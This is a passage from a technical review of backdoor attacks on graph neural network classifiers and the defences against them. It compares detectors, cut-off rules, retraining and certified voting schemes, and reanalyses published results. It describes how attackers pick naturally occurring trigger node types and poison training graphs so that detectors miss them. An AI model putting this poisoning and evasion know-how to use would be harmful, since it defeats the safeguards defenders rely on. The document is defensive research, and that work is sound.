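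Later methods have similar limits. *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) describes a method that selects images which stay in the largest cluster of their class, with the same neighbours, through successive layers of the network, then expands this group to a tenth of the data. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) uses CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, to separate clean images from poisoned ones. A defender of a graph classifier would need a comparable outside model for graphs. The cleaning method in *SAGE* (2026) avoids the selection problem by assuming that someone has already verified a small set of examples as clean or poisoned.

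A clean set doesn't guarantee detection either. In *Secure Transfer Learning*, two detectors given 1,000 clean images caught between 0% and 32% of the poisoned images when the victim trained only the final layers of a pre-trained network.

### Validation graphs from a different population

Sifting can create another problem because it favours typical examples, and a cut-off also depends on unusual clean graphs. If the sifted set leaves those out, its highest score will be too low and the detector will raise too many false alarms.

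Bashari and colleagues measured a similar effect by deleting the highest-scoring items from a contaminated set without checking them. They deleted as many items as there were bad ones, but some of the deleted items were clean. With 5% contamination, the false alarm rate rose to 3.6%, against a target of 1%.

A difference in graph size can cause errors in either direction. Suppose clean scores follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 0.10, and their mean is 0.10 for large molecules and 0.25 for small ones, where each deleted bond matters more. Let a trigger add 0.30 to any score, and let the defender set the cut-off two standard deviations above the validation mean:

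| Validation graphs | Graphs under test | Cut-off | False alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Large | 0.30 | 2.3% | 84% |
| Large | Small | 0.30 | 31% | 99% |
| Small | Large | 0.45 | 0.02% | 31% |

The detector in the second row flags nearly a third of clean graphs, which the defender would soon notice. The detector in the third row is more dangerous because it misses most of the triggers while raising almost no false alarms.

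Size also affects connectivity, which Downer and colleagues define as the ratio of edges to marked nodes. A connected part with m nodes and no rings has m − 1 edges, so its connectivity is (m − 1)/m, which is 0.80 for five atoms and 0.95 for 20. A cut-off set on small molecules could therefore flag a large clean one only because the explainer marked more atoms in it.

A change in the mix of classes has a more limited effect. Suppose that a cut-off flags 8% of clean graphs in class A and 0.5% in class B. If class A makes up 20% of the validation set, the overall rate is

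0.2 × 8% + 0.8 × 0.5% = 2%

If class A makes up 80% of the graphs under test, the rate rises to 6.5%. It can't exceed 8% unless the scores within a class also change.

The defender can correct for a known difference by giving more weight to the underrepresented validation graphs. Bashari and colleagues cite such methods by Tibshirani and colleagues for changes in the inputs and by Podkopaev and Ramdas for changes in the class mix. However, reweighting makes the cut-off less precise. If 10 of 50 validation graphs belong to class A and the defender weights them to count for 80% of the total, the cut-off is only about as precise as one set on 15 equally weighted graphs.

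Neither of the two main studies of graph detectors tests validation graphs from a different source. Downer and colleagues did find that a measure's usefulness can vary greatly between data sets. Against random triggers, connectivity was the weakest of their seven measures on PROTEINS but the strongest on IMDB-BINARY. This suggests that a mismatched cut-off could matter, but doesn't show how much it would raise the false alarm rate.

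### Triggers that ordinary graphs already contain

An attacker can also choose a trigger that occurs naturally, such as the node type in the attack by Sun and Dai. To choose the type, they first rate every node in the graphs without the target label by its degree centrality:

Degree centrality = number of edges at the node / (number of nodes in the graph − 1)

They add up these ratings for each type of node and choose the type with the lowest total. This type is either rare in graphs without the target label or usually has few neighbours there, so the model is unlikely to associate it with another label. The rule still allows the type to be common in graphs with the target label.

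With 3% of the training graphs poisoned, a single trigger node gave success rates between 86% and 99% on five data sets. Three trigger nodes raised the rate above 99% on all five. With 1% poisoned, one node still gave rates between 72% and 99%. Clean accuracy changed little, which suggests that few clean graphs with the other label contained the trigger, or that the model still used other evidence to classify them.

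Trusted graphs may contain such a trigger even if nobody has tampered with them, so a reliable source does not rule this out. If the score responds to the trigger, these graphs can score as high as the attacker's and raise the cut-off, just as contaminated graphs would.

Setting a separate cut-off for each predicted label could make the problem worse. The target class in Sun and Dai's AIDS experiment contains a fifth of the compounds. If a natural trigger occurred in 10% of all ordinary compounds, and the model gave all of those compounds the target label, they could make up about half of the validation graphs with that label. Even a 75th-percentile cut-off would then be as high as the scores of graphs containing the trigger.

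If the trigger doesn't affect the score, perhaps because the explainer rates only edges, backdoored graphs in the validation set don't shift the cut-off. But the attacker's graphs also get ordinary scores, so the detector still misses them.

These effects on the cut-off are inferred, not tested. Sun and Dai measured attack success and clean accuracy, not detection. Downer and colleagues came closest to testing them by using motifs, which also occur naturally, as triggers. The explainability score did poorly against these triggers, but they are also small and weak, so we can't tell whether their natural occurrence made them harder to detect.

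### Checking a validation set

Trusted graphs are most likely to be clean if the attacker never had access to their source. A laboratory could use compounds it tested itself, and a company could use records from before it accepted outside contributions. However, graphs from these safer sources may be less representative of current ones.

A defender with two independent sources of trusted graphs can compare them by taking 25 graphs from each, setting the cut-off at the highest score in one group, and counting how many graphs in the other exceed it. If both groups come from the same population, the expected number is about one, and the chance of five or more is only 2.5%. A higher count than expected suggests that the sources differ or that one of them is contaminated.

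Resampling can reveal a cut-off that depends on one or two graphs. The defender repeatedly samples 50 graphs from the set of 50, allowing repeats, and recalculates the cut-off each time. Each graph is missing from about 36% of the samples. If one bad graph scores 0.8 and the others score at most 0.3, the cut-off will be 0.8 in 64% of the samples and no higher than 0.3 in the rest. If there are two bad graphs, both are missing from 13% of the samples, so the cut-off still drops in some of them. Removing one graph at a time would not reveal the problem in that case, because the remaining bad graph would keep the cut-off high.

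The defender should check the highest-scoring trusted graphs before deleting any. Bashari and colleagues had the 50 highest-scoring items in their reference sets labelled and removed only the true outliers. With 5% contamination and a target false alarm rate of 1%, using the cleaned sets caught 79% more outliers than using the uncleaned ones, and the actual false alarm rate was 0.8%. Their theorem covers checking at most (target rate) × (n + 1) items in a set of n, which is only two graphs for a set of 50 and a target of 5%. For a molecule, checking might mean repeating the laboratory test or rebuilding the graph from the original record.

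Resampling the validation set can't reveal that the whole set comes from the wrong population, because every draw has the same bias. The defender also needs to compare the validation graphs with incoming ones by size, density, node types and predicted labels. An unexpectedly high share of flagged graphs could mean either an attack or a mismatch between the validation graphs and the incoming ones.

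For triggers like Sun and Dai's, the defender could replace one node in each validation graph with each known node type in turn. If the model gives most of the graphs the same label after one type is inserted, that type may be a trigger. This test would take little compute for molecules, which contain few types of atom, but Sun and Dai don't try it. A rare atom might also strongly affect a clean model's predictions, so the defender would need to compare the result with what chemists know about that atom.

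## Detectors that use no clean graphs

A detector that needs no trusted graphs avoids the problems of contaminated and unrepresentative ones. Guan and colleagues designed XGBD to work without them. They argue that requiring a clean validation set is "not always realistic in practice" because people often train on graphs published by third parties or collected from untrusted websites. *DShield* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) makes the same objection and adds that such sets take a lot of resources to create. Downer and colleagues got their results with only 20 clean graphs, which suggests that the set doesn't have to take many resources, but a defender who can't vouch for any source still can't be sure that those 20 graphs are clean.

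Without clean graphs, the defender still needs a cut-off and has to base it on an assumption about the attack or the data, such as how many graphs carry the trigger.

### How XGBD works

XGBD builds on the observation that, early in training, a model's loss (its error on an example) tends to fall faster for poisoned images than for clean ones. Guan and colleagues first applied this directly to graphs by training a model for one pass through the data and flagging the 10% of graphs with the lowest loss. On AIDS, only 29% of the flagged graphs carried a trigger, and on ENZYMES, a collection of 600 protein structures in six classes, 38% did. Random selection would have given 10%. They suggest that the structure of a subgraph trigger is harder to learn than a simple patch on an image.

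XGBD is designed to widen the gap between the losses in four steps. Let ℓ = −ln P(label) be the usual loss, where the label comes from the training data.

1. **Train a model with a "trap" loss.** The defender minimises the average of (ℓ − γ)² instead of ℓ, with γ = 0.5. This holds most graphs near a loss of 0.5, where the model gives their label a probability of about 61%. Guan and colleagues expect the loss on poisoned graphs to fall far below 0.5 anyway, because they are easier to learn.
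2. **Extract an explanatory subgraph.** The default explainer, SubgraphX, looks for the small part that contributes most to the prediction. It rates each candidate by its Shapley value, an average of its effect in combination with different selections of the other nodes. The part can have at most four nodes on MUTAG and AIDS, and six on ENZYMES.
3. **Add the neighbours.** The defender adds every node that shares an edge with the subgraph, together with those edges, in case the explainer missed part of the trigger.
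4. **Compute the loss on the expanded subgraph.** The defender flags the graph if this loss is at most 0.00001, which means that the model gives the label a probability of at least 99.999%.

As written, the trap loss also penalises poisoned graphs whose loss falls below 0.5, but its pull weakens as the model becomes certain. With two labels, the pull is proportional to (0.5 − ℓ)(1 − P), which is 0.04 at a probability of 90% and only 0.000005 at 99.999%. The loss of a graph that the model learns very quickly can therefore fall below 0.5 and stay there. The same could happen to clean graphs with a natural feature that is as easy to learn as a trigger, and XGBD would then flag them.

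Guan and colleagues measured what each step adds:

| Version | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, loss on the whole graph | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Loss on the explanatory subgraph | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| The same, with neighbours added | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| The same, with the trap loss | 0.98 | 0.94 |

Most of the gain in AUC comes from the explanatory subgraph. The other two steps together raise the AUC by 0.02, which is less than the standard deviation of any of these results.

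The limits on the subgraph's size are close to the size of the triggers. By default, a trigger has about four nodes on MUTAG, three on AIDS and six or seven on ENZYMES. A real defender wouldn't know the trigger's size. However, XGBD also did well on MUTAG with triggers that made up 15% to 40% of the graph, and its results became steadier as the trigger grew.

Adding neighbours may work less well on dense graphs. In a collection such as IMDB-BINARY, the neighbours of four nodes could include most of the graph. The loss on the expanded part would then be close to the loss on the whole graph. Guan and colleagues tested only on sparse collections.

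### The tests and the retest of the explainability score

The tests used a poison rate of 10% and three attacks: random subgraphs, the optimised GTA attack, and an explainer-guided attack. In this version of the explainer-guided attack, the trigger replaced the most important nodes instead of the least important ones. XGBD's accuracy was between 0.92 and 0.98, although a detector that flagged nothing would have scored 0.90. The AUC is more informative:

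| Data set | Attack | XGBD | Anti-backdoor learning | Explainability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | Random subgraph | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| MUTAG | Explainer-guided | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| MUTAG | GTA | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| AIDS | Random subgraph | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| AIDS | Explainer-guided | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| AIDS | GTA | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| ENZYMES | Random subgraph | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
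| ENZYMES | Explainer-guided | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| ENZYMES | GTA | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.54 |

Anti-backdoor learning, a method from image research, ranks examples by their training loss. It is simpler than XGBD, but on AIDS, the largest of the three collections, it did at least as well as XGBD against every attack. XGBD also did worse than the seven-measure vote in nearly all of Downer and colleagues' later comparisons.

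In Guan and colleagues' retest, Jiang and Li's explainability score was only slightly better than guesswork. Guan and colleagues used GNNExplainer, which they describe as the original setting, but Jiang and Li used integrated gradients. Neither this retest nor Downer and colleagues' shows how well the score works with its original explainer.

The choice of explainer probably isn't the whole reason, because XGBD's AUC was still between 0.73 and 0.93 when it used GNNExplainer. The explainability score also depends on the prediction for the graph without the marked part, while XGBD uses only the marked part. Predictions for the leftover fragments may add more noise than information, but Guan and colleagues didn't test this.

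The cut-off also failed. On MUTAG with random triggers, the explainability score had an average accuracy of 0.44. Only 10% of the graphs carried a trigger, so the detector must have flagged at least 51% of the clean graphs, even if it missed every graph with a trigger. Jiang and Li's rule should flag about 5% of clean graphs with as few as 20 validation graphs. Guan and colleagues took the validation graphs from the test data but screened the training data, so a likely cause of the high rate is that the model had been fitted to the training data and not the test data.

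XGBD's running time depends almost entirely on the explainer. These are the average times in seconds per graph:

| Explainer | MUTAG | AIDS | ENZYMES |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGExplainer | 0.95 | 0.63 | 1.12 |
| GNNExplainer | 6.11 | 5.98 | 6.35 |
| SubgraphX | 25.62 | 23.21 | 87.81 |

Screening 2,000 AIDS compounds one at a time would take about 13 hours with SubgraphX and 21 minutes with PGExplainer. Detection seems to be about as good with PGExplainer, since the average AUC on MUTAG and AIDS is about 0.85 with either explainer. The comparison on ENZYMES is less reliable because, for two of the three attacks, the GNNExplainer results match those on MUTAG exactly, including the standard deviations, which suggests a copying error.

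### What takes the place of the clean set

XGBD's cut-off depends on knowledge that a defender wouldn't have. Guan and colleagues chose 0.00001 after seeing that the losses were close to zero for poisoned graphs and much larger for clean ones. They left automatic selection of the cut-off for future work.

The results were stable for a wide range of cut-offs below 0.01, so the exact value may not matter much. The trap loss also gives the cut-off a consistent meaning across data sets, because it is designed to keep clean graphs near the same loss in all of them. But the separation is not always as clear as the paper's plot of the losses suggests. In the plot, every poisoned graph has a loss below 0.005, and over 99% of clean graphs have a loss above that. This would give an AUC of at least 0.99, but all nine results in the table are lower.

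Activation clustering, another method from image research, assumes that the attacker poisons only a small share of the graphs. A backdoored model may give natural examples and trigger-carrying ones the same label for different reasons, so their internal activations can differ. In Guan and colleagues' version, the defender takes the activations from a late layer, reduces them to fewer dimensions and divides the graphs into two clusters. The defender treats the smaller cluster as poisoned unless it contains more than 15% of the graphs, in which case the defender accepts all of them as clean. At the 20% poison rate that Downer and colleagues use, the defender would accept every poisoned graph even if the clusters separated poisoned from clean graphs perfectly.

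The method's accuracy was between 0.88 and 0.93. Accepting every graph would have given 0.90, so these figures are weak evidence that the clusters isolated the triggers.

For anti-backdoor learning, Guan and colleagues flagged the 10% of graphs with the lowest loss, the same share as the poison rate they tested. When the two shares are equal, each missed poisoned graph means one false alarm, so the accuracy determines the detection rate. An accuracy of 0.89 means that the method missed 55% of the poisoned graphs. Across all nine tests, it caught between 40% and 55% of them. The rule would do worse if the two shares differed. At a poison rate of 3%, at least 70% of the flagged graphs would be clean, and at 20%, the rule would miss at least half of the poisoned ones.

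### Defences for nodes within one graph

Much of the recent work on defences concerns a different task, in which the model labels individual nodes in one large graph, such as papers in a citation network. The attacker usually attaches a small trigger to some of the nodes and changes their labels to the target label. Four of these defences also do without a clean set, and each looks for a different signal:

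- **RIGBD**, by Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) in *Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense*, deletes each edge with a probability of 50% and repeats this 20 times. The prediction for a poisoned node should change sharply whenever the edge to its trigger disappears.
- **DShield** compares the ordinary model with one trained without labels. If a node resembles others with its label only in the ordinary model, the label may be false. To catch clean-label attacks, Yu and colleagues also compare which features drive each prediction.
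- **MAD**, by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *Sanitizing Backdoored Graph Neural Networks*, uses three signals: widely spread feature values within a node, neighbours with very different internal representations, and unusually certain predictions.
- **PRAETORIAN**, by Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) in *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma*, measures how easily a model can reconstruct a node from its neighbours, and how much hiding the node changes the predictions for them. The idea is that an attacker needs either many related trigger nodes or a few very influential ones.

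RIGBD uses the order of the nodes' labels to set its cut-off. The defender ranks the nodes by how much their predictions change and takes the top node's label as the target label. The defender then goes down the list until two nodes in a row have labels other than the target, and flags every node above that pair. Against three attacks on OGB-arxiv, a large citation network, this rule caught 85% to 96% of the poisoned nodes with a precision of 90% to 96%. But it always flags at least one node, even in clean data.

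DShield, by Yu and colleagues, assumes that most nodes with any given label are clean. For each label, it looks for a cluster that contains more than half of its nodes and treats the rest as candidates. It then gives each label a suspicion score and looks for labels whose scores are unusually far from the median.

MAD fixes its limits at the most extreme 3% on each measure for two smaller networks and 1% for two larger ones. On Cora, a network of 2,708 papers, 3% is about 80 nodes, although the attacker poisons only ten. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge the limits may need tuning for each data set. They show how the attack success rate changes with each limit, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure that rate.

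In PRAETORIAN, the defender ranks the nodes by a combined score, finds the largest gap between adjacent scores within the top 10%, and selects the nodes above it. Because the data may not have been attacked, the defender takes no action if no label occurs at least five times among these nodes. On four clean networks, PRAETORIAN flagged between zero and 3.2 nodes on average.

*Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* (2026) describes a method that needs no cut-off. The defender trains on every node but gives less weight to those that a model reconstructs poorly. In a clean graph, the reconstruction errors differ little, so the weights stay nearly equal and accuracy hardly changes.

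### How far the reported results can be trusted

The results for these defences vary greatly between papers. The clearest example is RIGBD against DPGBA, an attack whose triggers resemble ordinary nodes. These are the attack success rates after the defence:

| Network | Zhang, Lin and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues | Yang, Tang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.01% | 12.3% | 75.5% |
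| PubMed | 0.03% | 11.8% | 95.9% |
| Flickr | 0.00% | 12.8% | 85.7% |
| OGB-arxiv | 0.00% | 11.4% | 61.5% |

Some of the differences may come from the size of the attack. On Cora, RIGBD's inventors poisoned 40 nodes, while both later groups poisoned ten. But on OGB-arxiv, Yang, Tang and colleagues poisoned 565 nodes, as the inventors did, and used triggers of the same size. They also tuned each attack to be strong before testing the defences, which may explain part of the gap. Whatever the cause, the near-zero rates in the original paper don't hold for every version of the attack.

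XGBD also did poorly when Yu and colleagues adapted it to nodes. On Cora, the GTA attack succeeded 96% of the time without a defence, 97% with XGBD using PGExplainer and 84% with XGBD using GNNExplainer. Yu and colleagues argue that models often rely on small subgraphs for clean nodes too. XGBD did much better in some clean-label tests. For example, with GNNExplainer it reduced one attack's success rate on Cora from 82% to 5%.

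### Using the node defences on whole graphs

Of the four node defences, only DShield has results for whole graphs. Yu and colleagues adapted it by comparing representations of graphs instead of nodes. On ENZYMES, PROTEINS and a collection of handwritten digits converted to graphs, it cut the success rates of three attacks from at least 99% to at most 4.3%. On two collections, it also cut the success rate of an attack similar to Sun and Dai's, with a natural type of node as the trigger, from at least 97% to zero. This is encouraging because DShield doesn't depend on an explainer that rates only edges.

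However, the classifiers in the three-attack tests were weak. Without a defence, they labelled only 23% to 33% of clean ENZYMES graphs and 36% to 38% of the digits correctly. The search for an unusual label also fails when there are only two labels, as in PROTEINS, AIDS and MUTAG. Two scores are equally far from their median, so the rule must treat both labels as targets or neither. As with Meta-Sift, a clean-label attack on a small class can break the assumption that most of the graphs in that class are clean.

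RIGBD's signal would be easy to compute for whole graphs because it needs only repeated predictions. Randomly deleting half the edges would leave a four-node trigger with five edges intact only 3% of the time. But it would also break an average MUTAG compound into at least eight pieces, so the predictions for clean molecules might change just as much.

Its cut-off also works better with many labels. Suppose the ranking puts all the poisoned graphs first, and a share q of the clean graphs have a label other than the target. The expected number of clean graphs flagged before two other labels appear in a row is

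(1 + q)/q² − 2

When all labels are equally common, this is close to zero with 40 labels and 4 with two. If 80% of the clean graphs have the target label, it rises to 28.

MAD's feature measure would be useless for many collections of molecules. An atom's features often record only its type, as a single 1 in a row of zeros, so the values have the same spread for every atom. The certainty of the prediction could be used unchanged, but a clean model's prediction for an ordinary graph can also be very certain.

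Yang, Tang and colleagues exclude defences for whole graphs from their comparison because those defences address a different problem. PRAETORIAN searches for added trigger nodes that influence their neighbours' labels. Graph classifiers don't label individual nodes, and the random-subgraph attack adds no nodes.

The gap rule is easier to transfer, because a defender could apply it to any score, including XGBD's loss. It would need a wider search range, since at a poison rate of 20% the gap between poisoned and clean graphs would lie outside the top 10%. It would also be less reliable on small collections. With 150 training molecules, the top 10% contains only 15 scores, and the largest gap among them could easily arise by chance.

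## Removing the trigger from a graph, or the graph from the training data

Flagging a graph stops an attack only if the defender then rejects or repairs the graph at test time, or removes it from the training data and retrains the model. Some defences skip flagging and classify pieces of every graph, hoping that most pieces contain too little of the trigger to affect their classification.

### Refusing a flagged graph or repairing it

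Refusing to classify a flagged graph suits tasks in which a person can take over. In the Bitcoin and Twitter tests by Zhang and colleagues, the target label lets a fraudster escape detection, so sending a flagged graph to a human reviewer keeps the attacker from getting that label. But every false alarm leaves a clean graph without an automatic answer.

Jiang and Li repair the graph instead. They delete every edge the explainer marked during scoring, then use the model's prediction for the remaining graph. This adds almost no work, because computing fidelity already required the model's output on the graph without those edges.

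On MUTAG, with a trigger a fifth the size of the average graph, the repair cut the attack success rate from 77% to 5%. The defence alters only flagged graphs, so the detector must have flagged at least 94% of the molecules on which the attack had worked. In some other settings the rate fell to zero. Rates this low may be below a clean model's baseline. On AIDS, with the same relative trigger size, the repair caused the 4-point drop in clean accuracy mentioned earlier.

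Jiang and Li argue that a wrongly flagged graph is usually still classified correctly after the repair, because several edges jointly decide a clean prediction and the remaining ones should still lead to the correct label. That may be true of a typical clean graph, but the clean graphs that the detector flags are those whose predictions depend heavily on the marked edges.

The score is the probability of the original label for the marked edges alone, minus its probability for the graph without them. If the score is above 0.5, the second probability must be below 0.5. All three data sets have only two labels, so the repaired graph then gets the other one. A correctly classified clean graph with such a score is therefore always misclassified after the repair. If the cut-off is 0.5 or higher, the repair reverses the label of every flagged graph.

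With a lower cut-off, some flagged clean graphs keep their label after the defender deletes the marked edges, but some triggers also keep working. Suppose the cut-off is 0.3 and the marked edges alone give the original label a probability of 0.95, while the rest of the graph gives it 0.60. The score is 0.35, so the defender flags the graph, but deleting the marked edges doesn't change the label. That is the right result if the graph is clean, but if it carries a trigger, the repair has failed. This can happen when the explainer marks only part of a large trigger and the unmarked edges still work.

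In the experiment on mutagens with a nitro group, deleting the decisive edges changed 97% of the predictions. A defender who wrongly flagged those molecules and deleted the same edges would therefore label nearly all of them harmless, whereas refusing to classify them would leave them unlabelled. With more than two labels, a repair can also move a trigger-carrying graph from the target label to another wrong one. This would count as a success for the defence because it lowers the attack success rate.

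### When deletion damages the graph

Zhang and colleagues tested a cruder deletion that shows how much damage it can do. They searched every graph for its densest patch, told the search the trigger's true size, and removed the edges of whatever it found:

| Data set | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin | 70% | 53% | 78% | 71% |
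| Twitter | 69% | 58% | 82% | 77% |
| COLLAB | 75% | 59% | 75% | 74% |

The search rarely found the trigger, so the attack kept working. Clean accuracy also fell by 11 to 17 points, which suggests that removing even a few edges from clean graphs can make them harder to classify. An explainer should identify a trigger's edges more accurately, but on a clean graph it selects the edges that matter most to the prediction, and removing those could do even more harm than removing a dense patch.

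Sparse graphs are especially easily broken apart by removing edges. When the adaptive mask marks half the edges of a molecule, the repaired graph is a set of fragments unlike anything in the training data, so its new label may be unreliable.

Even a perfect deletion doesn't restore the edges that a random-subgraph trigger replaced. On MUTAG the loss is small, since four random atoms have less than one bond among them on average. Deletion also does little against triggers made of missing edges or a type of node, and it leaves the nodes that the attack in *BadImplant* adds, so the readout still includes them.

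### Discarding training graphs and retraining

Discarding flagged training graphs avoids these problems because nobody has to locate the trigger inside them. But the new model still learns from every poisoned graph the detector missed. The imaginary detector described earlier missed six of 30 poisoned molecules and wrongly flagged 12 of 120 clean ones. Discarding everything it flagged would leave a poison rate of about 5%, enough for the 77% success rate on MUTAG. The new backdoor may be weaker if the detector missed those graphs because their triggers had little influence, but retraining could also make the model rely more on those triggers.

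False alarms remove clean graphs from the training data, and graph datasets are small. In *MADE*, which presents a defence of the same name, Lin, Li and Wang (2024) contrast the 600 graphs in ENZYMES and 2,000 in AIDS with the 60,000 images in CIFAR-10. They argue that discarding graphs could therefore harm a model considerably, so the defender has to identify the poisoned ones very accurately.

The loss may also fall mainly on one class. Suppose the 120 clean molecules include 40 of a rarer class. Twelve false alarms spread in proportion to class size would remove 10% of each class, but twelve in the rarer class would remove 30% of it. If the detector flags a natural chemical group as a trigger, the defender discards the examples from which the model should learn about that group. A clean-label attack causes a similar loss even without false alarms, because every poisoned graph the defender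 removes comes from the target class.

No published experiment appears to have measured the attack success rate after discarding flagged graphs and retraining a graph classifier on the rest. Two comparisons come close. *GraphProt* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2025) reports attack success rates of about 21% for a defence based on Downer and colleagues' detector, but doesn't explain what the defence does with flagged graphs. Lin, Li and Wang compare three ways of training after isolating suspicious graphs. One is ordinary training, but they don't make clear whether it uses only the remaining graphs, and the text gives no attack success rate for it.

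Their own method keeps the suspicious graphs and tries to neutralise the triggers. It selects graphs whose neighbouring nodes have unusually similar or dissimilar features, then fills up the suspicious set with graphs on which the model has a low loss. On AIDS, the average similarity of neighbours was 0.98 in clean graphs and 0.85 in graphs poisoned by the GTA attack. With a poison rate of 10%, the selection gave these results (the paper's headings for precision and recall are swapped, so the detection rates come from the column headed precision):

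| Share of training graphs isolated | Poisoned graphs caught | Clean graphs isolated |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 82% | 2.0% |
| 15% | 89% | 6.8% |
| 20% | 95% | 11.7% |

A defender who discarded these sets would lose nearly six times as many clean graphs at a 95% detection rate as at 82%.

MADE instead learns a mask that weakens edges between dissimilar nodes. On the suspicious graphs, training lowers the probability of the given label, which is probably the attacker's. On graphs that look clean, it maintains ordinary accuracy and keeps predictions with and without the mask similar. The model also applies the mask at test time. Averaged over three types of network, MADE reduced GTA's success rate on AIDS from 99.9% to 2.7%, while clean accuracy fell from 96.4% to 93.9%. On PROTEINS and ENZYMES, the attack success rate fell from 100% to zero and accuracy rose by about 3 to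 4 points.

Masking mattered because making the model unlearn entire suspicious graphs lowered its accuracy. On PROTEINS, accuracy had dropped by more than 15% by the time Lin, Li and Wang had removed the backdoor this way. Discarding the graphs might reduce accuracy less, since it doesn't push the model away from the natural structures they contain. All the graph-classification results are for GTA, which changes node features as well as edges. A trigger that leaves neighbouring nodes as similar as before would be harder to isolate.

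Zhang, Lin and colleagues also assume that detection will be incomplete, so their node defence, RIGBD, combines detection with a training method intended to produce a robust model even if some poisoned nodes are missed. Nobody seems to have tested this combination on whole graphs.

### Voting on random samples of a graph

A defender who doesn't trust the detector can treat every incoming graph as suspicious. Zhang and colleagues make 100 copies of the graph, each of which keeps the true status (connected or not) of a random 10% of the node pairs and treats all other pairs as unconnected. The classifier labels every copy, and the most common label becomes the graph's final label. A small trigger is missing from most copies, so it can't determine the final label.

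This gives a certificate, a proof that no trigger up to a certain size can change the result for a particular graph. Let S be the number of node pairs in the graph, z the number kept in each copy, and R the number the trigger may change. The label is safe if

C(S − R, z) / C(S, z) > 1.5 − p

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and p is a cautious estimate of the winning label's share of the vote. The left side is the probability that a copy contains none of the changed pairs. The condition ensures that the label keeps more than half the votes even if every affected copy switches.

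The formula also shows why the guarantee disappears for larger triggers. If all 100 copies agree, p is 0.933 at the 99.9% confidence level that Zhang and colleagues use, so the left side must exceed 0.567. With 10% of the pairs kept, the left side is roughly 0.9 to the power R, so R can be at most 5. A three-node trigger changes up to three pairs and a four-node trigger up to six, so with these settings the certificate can never cover more than three nodes, however large the graph. On Twitter, every certified size was below 10% of the average number of nodes, while the default trigger size is 20%.

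The vote can still help beyond its guarantee. With the default trigger on Twitter, it lowered the attack success rate by 39 points and clean accuracy by only 2. The vote made almost no difference when the trigger grew to 30% of the average graph. The defender also has to train the classifier on sampled graphs, which raised the backdoored model's accuracy under the vote from 43% to 69% and lowered the attack success rate from 97% to 35%.

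### GraphProt

GraphProt is for a defender who can't retrain or inspect the model, for example because another company owns it. It needs only the incoming graph and a few queries to the model:

1. **Filter the graph.** GraphProt splits the nodes into two clusters by their connections and, separately, into two by their features. It removes the nodes that fall in the smaller cluster both times, since a trigger should be a small and unusual part of the graph.
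2. **Sample five subgraphs.** Random sampling keeps 20% of the remaining nodes and any edges between them. Topology sampling divides the nodes into clusters by their connections, a fifth as many clusters as there are nodes, and takes one random node from each. A third version does the same but also sets a random 20% of the feature values to zero.
3. **Take a vote.** The model classifies each subgraph and the most common label wins.

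These are the attack success rates for GTA with five-node triggers against a graph convolutional network:

| Data set | No defence | Clean model | Random | Topology | Topology and features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS | 99.8% | 16.5% | 19.5% | 14.2% | 5.8% |
| ENZYMES | 97.1% | 20.4% | 27.1% | 14.3% | 9.7% |
| DHFR | 100% | 15.3% | 23.5% | 17.6% | 14.0% |
| NCI1 | 99.5% | 9.4% | 19.4% | 15.2% | 16.4% |
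| PROTEINS | 74.4% | 21.4% | 18.5% | 11.2% | 19.7% |
| COLLAB | 94.4% | 10.3% | 16.2% | 17.4% | 19.1% |

Against GTA, topology sampling lowered the average attack success rate to 15%, about the same as for a model with no backdoor, and reduced clean accuracy by 3 points. The success rate isn't close to zero because GTA's triggers can mislead even a clean model. Against the random-subgraph attack, topology sampling lowered the average from 73% to 12%, compared with 6% for a clean model. Against motifs, the average fell from 90% to 15%, compared with 8% for a clean model.

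Random sampling works when most samples contain none of the trigger's edges. A 20% sample of a 16-atom compound has three atoms. If the trigger covers five atoms, 79% of samples include at most one of them and therefore none of the trigger's edges. If it covers eight, only half of the samples miss its edges, and the vote could go either way. In tests on the AIDS dataset, where the average graph has 15.69 nodes, the attack success rate rose sharply once the trigger had about eight nodes.

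It is surprising that accuracy falls so little when the model sees only three atoms at a time, most of them without bonds. Zhang and colleagues' model did badly on samples it hadn't been trained on, and GraphProt doesn't retrain the model. Atom types alone may largely identify the class in AIDS, but this wouldn't explain why the losses are small on every data set. The results also depend on the experimental setup. *Defense-as-a-Service* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, gives a clean accuracy of 68% for the backdoored network on ENZYMES, while Lin, Li and Wang report 36% for the same type of network, data set and attack.

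Only random sampling has a certificate. If a sample consists of s random draws from n nodes, with repeats allowed, it misses all r nodes of a trigger with probability (1 − r/n)ˢ. The label can't change if the gap between the shares of the top two labels is greater than

2 × [1 − (1 − r/n)ˢ]

because each affected sample can take a vote from the first label and give it to the second. For a 16-atom compound and three draws, this condition allows at most three trigger nodes even if the vote is unanimous. The limit stays at three for much larger graphs, since the samples grow with them. This is no larger than Zhang and colleagues' limit, but the guarantee in *GraphProt* also covers changes to node features, and a second theorem covers added nodes.

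In the certificate tests, with 1,000 samples per graph, GraphProt certified the correct label for 36.0% of clean AIDS graphs and 24.1% of clean NCI1 graphs. Random sampling was also the weakest version of GraphProt in practice. Across three types of network, GTA's average success rate against it was 21%, the same as against the defence based on Downer and colleagues' detector, but random sampling lost less clean accuracy (3.8 points, compared with 5.9). The theorems also apply to samples from the incoming graph, not the filtered one. A trigger could change the clusters and so make the filter remove different natural nodes, an effect the theorems don't address.

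### Splitting a graph so that each change affects one vote

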